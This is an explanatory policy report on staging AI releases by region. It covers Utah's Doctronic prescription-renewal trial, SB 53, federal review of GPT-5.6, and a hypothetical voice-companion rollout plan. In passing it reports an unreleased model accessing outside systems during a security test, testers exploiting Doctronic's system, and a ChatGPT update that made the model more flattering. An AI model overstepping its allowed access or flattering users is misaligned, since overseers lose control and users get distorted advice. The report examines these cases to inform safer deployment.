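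A small pilot can trigger the report. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and it sets no minimum number of users. A lab would therefore have to publish its report by the day it gave 500 ordinary customers access to a new model, but not if it gave the model only to 20 outside testers. The definition doesn't mention where the users are, so a San Francisco lab couldn't avoid the report by launching in Utah first.

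Many regional rollouts won't trigger it, though, because they add a feature to a model that the company has already released. OpenAI could offer group chats in Oregon a month before Ohio without publishing anything new, as long as it hadn't substantially changed the model. The duty to report incidents wouldn't help much either, because it covers events such as a stolen model or a loss of control that injures someone. A company could know for months that its agent was paying the wrong people without having to tell California.

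### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox. The office can temporarily waive particular rules for a company by agreement, in return for safeguards and data. National Law Review describes earlier agreements covering a mental health app for schools and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions. In January 2026, Texas opened a sandbox that lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months and requires quarterly reports. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) also names Arizona and Delaware as states with active sandboxes.

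Utah's best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, said the company chose Utah partly because the state had the "most mature AI sandbox". Doctronic went where the rules would let it operate, as Uber did when it moved to Arizona. But Utah reviewed Doctronic's plan before the launch, receives monthly reports and can end the trial at any time.

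The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The list includes statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, asthma inhalers, diabetes pills, blood thinners, vitamins and ibuprofen. Doctronic may not renew controlled substances, change a dose or start a new treatment. Despite the word "draft", both sides signed the agreement in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, and the state can extend it once by up to another 12.

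A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. Doctronic checks the prescription against a national database of pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. The AI either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back to a physician.

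Physicians do less checking as the trial goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The agreement counts patients across all 192 drugs, not separately for each drug or class. The first 250 patients would average little more than one per drug, and most would probably be taking a few common drugs, so phase 1 could end before the AI had handled any requests for some of the riskier ones. Counting each class separately would prevent that and let Doctronic move statins to phase 2 while physicians kept checking blood thinners.

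The conditions for moving to the next phase are also vague. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI but sets no minimum rate. In its reply to critics, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised only that the AI must show "consistent safety" first.

Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions, has a proper stage gate. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. If physicians would agree with the AI 97% of the time in the long run, it would have about a one in eight chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second.

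### Doctronic's results so far

Doctronic's Utah pilot was still in phase 1 seven months after its launch in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

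Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first physician would hesitate over about 65 of these, and the second would still not approve about 22 of those. Those 22 patients wouldn't necessarily be harmed, since the physicians may only have wanted a recent blood test.

The 97% figure is probably too high. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so this could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. Even 97% would be below the 98% Utah requires of Legion, though the two companies renew prescriptions for different drugs and may count agreement differently.

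When the AI declined to renew a prescription, physicians agreed 69% of the time and thought it too cautious in the other 31%. Oskowitz said Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who were turned away needlessly, but the agreement rates apply only to the AI before the change. If Doctronic makes the AI approve noticeably more renewals, physicians should review another 250 patients before the state relies on the old figures.

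About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Outside testers had found ways to exploit the system, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. By the rule of three, even 250 patients without a serious incident would be consistent with an incident rate of up to 1.2%. Physicians were also checking every renewal, so the absence of reported incidents reflects the safety of the AI with physician review. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

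### The critics

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had begun. On 20 April, 11 of its members asked the state to suspend it, arguing that each refill is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect. The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for phase 1, but it didn't address the board's concern about what would happen once physicians stopped reviewing every renewal.

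The American College of Physicians (2026) objected that high agreement rates don't by themselves show that an AI can safely work alone. Before physicians stop approving renewals in advance, it wanted independent evidence on whether the AI misses important problems. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that physicians under pressure to work quickly may approve whatever an AI recommends. Utah could test for this by having physicians decide a random sample of cases before they see the AI's answer. If they agreed with the AI much less often in that sample, the published agreement rates would be too high.

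Critics also worried that the pharmacy database shows the AI which drugs a patient has collected, but not their blood pressure, laboratory results or new diagnoses. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record or arrange a free video visit with a physician. It rejected this because about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and these patients may have the most to gain. It proposed instead that Doctronic recommend these steps and record why a patient declined.

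The officials argued that a full record mattered less because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But the list includes the thyroid drug levothyroxine, and patients on it usually have a blood test about once a year. In the same memorandum, the officials proposed requiring a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list.

They also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and asking patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each renewal. By July, Utah had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Reviewing every renewal in phase 1 protected patients while experts argued about the list. But the dangers of these drugs were already well known, so the board could have raised them before the launch if asked. Utah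 had consulted other clinicians, who removed some drugs, and has since set up a working group with the board.

It was also unclear who was responsible for mistakes, and the law professor Michelle Mello criticised the contract for this, TechTarget reported. The contract preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Utah's officials proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

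Doctronic may need federal approval in addition to a state waiver. The Food and Drug Administration regulates some medical software, but Perrone reported that it had not authorised any AI chatbot and planned a hands-off approach. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for permission.

In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which one approved use of AI quickly leads to many more. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October, Utah also had trials with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had joined. More trials could produce more evidence, but the office has to read every company's monthly reports closely enough to notice problems.

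### GPT-5.6 and federal review

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days to examine the most advanced models for national security risks before their public release. Officials had not finished designing the scheme when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI at first gave the strongest version, Sol, to only about 20 customers.

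The government's request that OpenAI slow its next model's release came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.

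OpenAI had good reason to agree to a voluntary request, since an export-control order had forced Anthropic to switch off two models two weeks earlier. OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks. It said such a process shouldn't become the default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

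Sol was released in stages by customer rather than by state, so an approved company could use it while a neighbouring company waited. That suits a model whose main danger is cyberattacks, which cross borders easily. California's report would probably have been due even at this stage, because SB 53 exempts a release to a small group of customers only if they are mainly there to evaluate the model.

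Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to how the administration was choosing companies: "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI hadn't named the chosen customers, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had picked those best placed to find flaws or those with the best connections. The government could have published its criteria without revealing the names.

### One national rule or fifty experiments?

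AI companies have long complained that rules differ from state to state. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that sought a similar result without Congress. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a draft national law that would override many state rules but spare others, including those on child safety.

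The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026. In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, and in May Colorado replaced that law with a narrower one. So federal pressure can change a state's rules without a final court ruling, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. A lab planning a launch in early 2027 has to follow SB 53 and be ready for the RAISE Act on 1 January, unless Congress or a court overrides those laws.

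Defenders of state laws often quote Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. State AI laws partly fit this idea. Illinois bans AI therapy and its neighbours may not, so researchers could compare what happens to people in distress on each side of the border. But someone would have to measure whether fewer people came to harm, because the fines Illinois issues will only identify companies that broke its law.

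Utah does better because it collects data and publishes some of it. When the state announced the trial, it promised findings that could inform policy elsewhere (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). But the trial has no comparison group. People who choose a chatbot may be healthier or better organised than those who wait for a doctor, so if they take their medicine more regularly, the AI may not be the reason.

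Utah could solve this by randomly sending half the applicants to a doctor by video. Suppose 70% of patients normally keep taking their medicine and the AI raises that share to 75%. Researchers would need about 1,250 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and phases 1 and 2 already require 1,250 patients with the AI. At Doctronic's advertised price of $39 a visit, one visit for each of the other 1,250 patients would cost about $49,000. Detecting rare injuries would still require far more patients, a number several states could reach only by combining their data.

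Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Texas and Wyoming can also waive rules. If each state defines agreement and harm in its own way, the results of four trials of 1,250 patients each will be hard to combine. If the states agree on definitions first, they can pool data on 5,000 patients and will have a better chance of noticing a drug that causes problems only where, for example, few people can get a blood test. A national law could require common definitions while letting each state decide whether to allow the trial.

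## When should a lab stage by region, and which regions should go first?

Whether a lab should release a feature by region depends on whom the feature could hurt and how soon anyone would notice. Utah is a sensible place to test Doctronic's AI prescription renewals because the patients, pharmacists and officials who might notice a mistake there all deal with the same pharmacies and rules. But to check whether a new version of its app crashes, Doctronic could send it to a random 1% of users, wherever they live, and find out within hours.

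### Regions, random shares or vetted users

Releasing by region suits features whose harms fall mainly on users and take months to appear, such as dependence on a chatbot. It also suits features that affect people who don't use them, as Facebook's Explore Feed test affected publishers, and features that rely on local services. For example, a health assistant that tells people to call an ambulance needs the right local number and an emergency service that answers it.

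A canary release to a random share of users is better than staging by region for faults that appear quickly. A lab can also spread a change over time. In July, Google (2026) announced a change to its trial AI features for businesses that would roll out over up to 15 days.

Some AI capabilities help attackers as well as defenders, and these should go to vetted users first, wherever they live. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI calls for "controlled acceleration", or getting advanced capabilities to "trusted defenders" quickly while keeping safeguards and monitoring in place. In September, Google similarly gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to selected users, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

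Labs can use several of these methods in turn. According to Google's *Release notes* (2026), Gemini Spark went to trusted testers in May, and then to adults in the United States on the most expensive plan. A lab could also randomly choose which of the people who want the feature in the first region get it at once, and use the rest as a comparison group.

A lab can also release different parts of one product in different ways. If an agent keeps a calendar, makes payments and finds security flaws, the lab could release the calendar to random shares of users worldwide, the payments one region at a time, and the flaw-finding only to security teams it has vetted. This takes more engineering than a single launch, and the lab has to make sure users can't get the restricted skill through the public parts.

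### What makes a good first region?

A lab that decides to release by region should look for nine things:

| What to look for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A regulator with the staff and powers to examine the plan | Somebody outside the company can object before anyone gets hurt |
| Company staff who speak the local language | They can read complaints and check what the feature told people |
| Hospitals, banks or police that record incidents and share figures | The company can learn of harm even if users never contact it |
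| Health and emergency services with spare capacity | People can get help when the feature fails them |
| Courts or complaints bodies that ordinary people can afford to use | Injured people can get compensation, and the company has more reason to be careful |
| Users of different ages, incomes and abilities | Faults that affect only some groups have a chance to appear |
| Enough users | Rare harms have a chance to appear |
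| A local need for the feature | The people who take the risk also benefit |
| Willingness to take part | The public and the authorities have had a real chance to refuse |

Staff who speak the language are also needed before the launch. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a technical report on a model for Indian languages, advises deployers to run safety tests in the users' language before deployment and to filter the model's answers to suit the jurisdiction.

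These criteria often conflict. The most willing government may also be the one that scrutinizes companies least, as Uber found in Arizona. A lab should therefore treat some criteria, including oversight, language, emergency services and legal remedies, as minimum requirements, and consider willingness only among the regions that meet them. Otherwise it could choose a region for its willing government even though the region lacks an ambulance service.

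Variety also makes rare harms harder to detect. Suppose a country has 300,000 users and 5% of them speak a minority language. If no user suffers a certain harm, the lab can rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 for the country as a whole, but only a rate above 1 in 5,000 for the 15,000 minority speakers. The lab may need to invite more minority speakers or begin with one language.

The places with the most to gain from a feature may also be the least able to cope if it fails. An AI health adviser could do the most good where doctors are scarce, but patients there would have trouble getting a second opinion. Good services, however, can hide a fault. If a health adviser tells people with chest pain to wait until morning, nobody may die in a region where a neighbour calls an ambulance anyway and it arrives quickly. The lab should count the bad advice as well as the deaths, or the feature will seem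 safer than it would be where ambulances take an hour.

A lab that always applied the same criteria would keep starting in the same few rich countries. Those countries would bear most of the early risk, and the lab would learn little about conditions elsewhere. The lab could instead choose at random from all the places that meet the minimum requirements.

### Should a lab start at home?

A lab is usually most accountable in its own country. Its executives have to answer to lawmakers and reporters there, and their families and friends may use the product. Head office can also read the complaints made there. A user in India warned about Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, but the warning apparently reached nobody in charge, which might not have happened in Microsoft's home country.

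American labs can also get help from the federal government. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that federal agencies have classified intelligence and expertise in cyber and biological defence that no company can replicate. This is a strong reason to have those agencies test a dangerous model before its release, wherever it is released. Their help matters much less for a companion chatbot, because its early users are more likely to need mental health care.

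Some products launch first in their maker's home region. Google offered Gemini for Home, its household voice assistant, only in North America for some time before adding 16 countries, according to Android Central's *Gemini for Home is finally expanding to more countries*. But launching across the whole United States is hardly a cautious first step. The country has more than 340 million people, so even if only 1% of them used a new feature, a fault could reach 3.4 million users.

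Releasing a feature first in a small country exposes fewer people to it, and the country may also have better records. Denmark, for instance, has national health registers that make it easier to follow what happens to patients. But a small country has less power over a foreign company. If Danish users were 1% of a lab's customers, the lab could ignore their complaints or leave Denmark without losing much money.

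An American lab should, by default, start with a capped number of users in one American city, which avoids exposing millions of people at home. It could invite 50,000 volunteers, who could compare experiences while local hospitals watch for harm. If the lab prefers to start abroad, it should say publicly what the chosen country offers that the United States doesn't. Better incident records would be a good reason, but a lab that wants less attention if the release goes wrong should start at home.

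### What labs' own policies say

The labs' safety frameworks offer little guidance on which region to start with. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 bases safeguards on what a model can do, such as help somebody make a biological weapon. It urges countries to harmonise their rules but doesn't discuss releasing a model in one country before another.

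OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how it meets legal requirements such as California's and the EU's. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers and considers a model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards. Its sections on risk tiers, safeguards and incidents don't set an order for releasing models by country. Amazon promises not to deploy a model that reaches a critical capability threshold until it has suitable safeguards, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

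These policies leave out geography, which makes sense for the disasters they mainly address, since a weapon made in one country can kill people in another. But they give little protection against harms that build up one user at a time. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. It probably wouldn't cover an AI companion that gradually isolated 10,000 people from their friends, even though regional release is most useful against that kind of harm.

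*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that seven developers described the stages of a model's release. It mentions availability in certain jurisdictions as one possible stage, but the passage it quotes from Google doesn't mention countries. In that passage, a model may go from internal testing to trusted testers and then to a small portion of users. Google's release of Spark was more geographic than that description suggests.

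Labs offer business customers some geographic controls, but not for staging releases. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, reports that Anthropic lets customers choose whether their requests are processed in the United States or anywhere in the world. That choice determines where the computers are, not where the users are. OpenAI did limit its June preview of GPT-5.6 to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), but only after the government asked it to restrict the release.

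*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that different levels of risk may call for different release strategies, and lists how to justify deployment decisions as an open problem. Labs could start by adding a page to their frameworks that says which harms would lead them to release by region and what they would require of the first region.

### Who should choose the early users?

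A company that chooses its own early testers invites accusations of favouritism, and the testers may soften their criticism for fear of losing access. Since 2021, some AI researchers have argued that a neutral "staged release board" or government auditors should decide who gets early access instead.

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes how a review board could work, though only for researcher access. A developer would say which models were available, and researchers would propose studies. At least three board members, including one from the developer, would review each proposal. The developer would make the final decision, but outsiders would know if it had ignored the board's advice. Liang and colleagues also wanted each wider release to depend on conditions such as enough time for analysis and the model meeting a safety standard.

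More recent proposals would move some of that power to public bodies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and the most demanding work. Access would range from almost anyone at the lowest tier to only vetted organisations at the highest. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would certify each system's tier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise the riskiest models, and demand more tests or safeguards if the results were poor.

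These proposals concern who gets a system or whether it is safe enough to release, and a board that chose countries would face extra difficulties. A national institute would have an interest in its own country getting a cyberdefence tool early and a companion chatbot late, so the board would need members from several countries, including places likely to go first. It would also need to work fast, because a company that changes its product every week couldn't wait for quarterly meetings.

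The board would be more practical if it only set the minimum requirements for a first region and rejected any choice that failed them, leaving the company to choose among the rest. Such a board could have rejected Uber's move to Arizona. But it would work only if companies waited for its answer, and Microsoft started the tests in India without waiting for its joint board with OpenAI.

### A hypothetical plan for a voice companion

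*The lab, regions, people and figures in this plan are invented.*

Suppose a lab has built a voice companion that remembers its users and talks to them whenever they like. The lab fears that the companion might mishandle a crisis, and that users might lose touch with their friends over several months. It defines a serious incident as one in which a user comes to serious harm after the companion encouraged it or ignored clear signs of danger. Before expanding to another region, the lab wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 users will have a serious incident in six months.

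It can start in Arvania, its home country, or in Belmora or Corland:

| | Arvania | Belmora | Corland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 60 million | 6 million | 30 million |
| People expected to apply | 600,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of serious incidents the lab would learn of | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Users needed to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 | 150,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Average number of people harmed before the lab learns of a case | 5 | 2 | 10 |
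| Crisis line | Day and night | Day and night | Closed at night |
| Staff who can review conversations in the local language | 40 | 12 | None |

The number of users comes from the rule of three, adjusted for incidents the lab wouldn't hear about. The average number of people harmed before the lab hears of an incident depends only on the share of incidents it learns of. If it learns of half, two people will be harmed on average by the time it hears of one.

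The lab chooses Belmora first, Arvania second and Corland third. Belmora can supply enough users, and its hospitals share incident records, so the lab can get its answer with fewer people at risk. Its regulator has reviewed the plan and agreed to take part. Corland has long waits for counselling, so its people may benefit most from a companion, but a person in crisis there at 2 a.m. would have nobody to call. The lab will use the months in Belmora to hire reviewers for Corland and pay for Corland's crisis line to stay open all night.

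The release then has four stages:

| Stage | Who gets the companion | What must happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Two months | 5,000 people in Belmora, drawn at random from the applicants | The companion gives the right crisis number in at least 98% of conversations with signs of suicidal planning |
| 2. Six months | 60,000 people in Belmora, while the other 20,000 applicants wait | The 98% standard still holds, the lab finds no serious incidents, and a survey rules out a rise of more than 2 percentage points in the share of people who have lost touch with friends |
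| 3. Six months | 150,000 people in Arvania, while other applicants wait | The companion meets the stage 2 conditions again |
| 4. Six months | 5,000 people in Corland, then more if it meets the 98% standard, once the night service and reviewers are ready | The companion meets the crisis and survey conditions again, and reporting improves enough for the lab to check the incident rate |

At the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, about 90 of the 60,000 users would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the lab's detector would flag about 700 people in all. Belmora's 12 reviewers could divide these people among themselves, each checking the conversations of fewer than 60, provided users had agreed to this when they applied.

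At the end of stage 2, the lab surveys 4,000 users and 4,000 people still waiting. If about 10% of each group have lost touch with friends, the margin of error for the difference is roughly 1.3 percentage points. To pass, the users' figure can therefore be at most about 0.7 points higher than the waiting group's.

The lab stops adding users within 24 hours of any report of a serious incident. If it confirms the incident, it has to fix the cause and restart the six-month count. If the companion gives the right crisis number in fewer than 95% of relevant conversations in any week, the lab restores the previous version. Switching the companion off without warning could hurt people who have become attached to it, so the lab will normally keep a limited version running for existing users and give them a month's notice before closing it. It will shut the companion down at once only if keeping it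 running would be more dangerous.

**Who can stop the launch.** Ines Varga, the lab's head of user safety, can halt the launch in any region without asking anyone. A deputy covers nights and holidays, and Varga's pay doesn't depend on the launch. Only the board of directors can restart it, and the board must publish its reasons. Real labs already have related roles. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves relevant deployment decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends to the company's leaders whether a model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Varga's power is more useful in an emergency than a right to give advice, because she can act before the leaders meet.

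The lab puts $2 million into a compensation fund, about $33 for each user in Belmora. A panel of local doctors and lawyers decides claims within 60 days. Claimants have to show that the companion probably contributed to the harm, but not that the lab was careless. They can still go to court. If valid claims exceed the fund, the lab pays the difference.

Before stage 3, the lab publishes a report in the languages of all three regions, even if it cancels the product. The report includes the numbers of users, incidents and complaints, the versions people used, and the lab's reasons for continuing or stopping. It also lists what would make the lab reconsider. OpenAI's framework similarly requires the company to record foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a risk may no longer hold.

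Now suppose that Belmora's hospitals share fewer records than expected, so the lab would learn of only 30% of serious incidents there instead of 50%. It would need 100,000 users to meet its standard, but it expects only 80,000 applicants. Even if it gave the companion to all of them and lost its comparison group, it could rule out only a rate above 1 in 8,000. Relaxing the standard to 1 in 8,000 would mean changing the test to suit the region. The lab should instead start in Arvania, with 150,000 users, because it can get the evidence it decided it needed there.

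### What if a rival launches or the model changes?

This plan keeps the companion out of Arvania for at least eight months, and a rival could launch its own everywhere in that time. The lab's managers might argue that waiting protects nobody if people use the rival's product instead.

The managers could be right that waiting would do more harm if the rival's companion is much worse. Suppose 100,000 Arvanians would use the lab's companion immediately, and 40,000 of them would turn to the rival's if they had to wait. If the lab's companion seriously harms 1 in 2,000 users and the rival's harms 1 in 1,000, launching now would harm 50 people and waiting would harm 40. Waiting would do more harm only if more than half of them switched. The managers would therefore need evidence about how many people would switch and how dangerous the rival's companion was.

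The argument is stronger for misuse. Gipiškis and colleagues note that if one developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can choose that one. OpenAI's policy already allows it to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided this doesn't increase overall risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The article also mentions reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4.

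Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its policy therefore separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one, it promises to delay the model until it can make a strong safety case. But the lab that makes the companion would rarely have such a lead, because many companies can build a talking chatbot.

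Labs can still accept a delay when they see a reason for it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one kind of training after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a security test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But OpenAI was responding to something that had already gone wrong. Continuing to wait in Belmora is harder when nothing has happened, which is a good reason to set the waiting time before the launch.

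The lab can also save time without weakening its test by training Arvania's reviewers while the companion is in Belmora and writing most of the public report before the final figures arrive. It still needs the full six months to see whether people lose touch with their friends.

If the lab changes the model during the eight months, evidence about the old one may no longer apply. The lab could keep the same model throughout, apart from urgent fixes, but users in Belmora would miss improvements, including those that make the model safer. It could instead give each new version to a random half of the users in Belmora and test it on the difficult conversations that earlier versions had faced. If the new version handled them at least as well and complaints didn't rise over four weeks, the lab could continue the eight-month count without restarting it.

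It also needs a rule for when to restart the count. Anthropic publishes a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed. That rule suits weapons risks, but a companion could become more habit-forming without becoming more capable, much as the GPT-4o update made ChatGPT more flattering. The lab should therefore restart the six months whenever it changes the companion's memory or personality, or lets the companion start conversations. It should also record which version each user had, as *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* recommends for investigating incidents. The same 60,000 people could supply the new evidence, but they would have to use the changed companion for another six months. For that reason, the lab should save such changes for the end of a stage unless they fix something dangerous.
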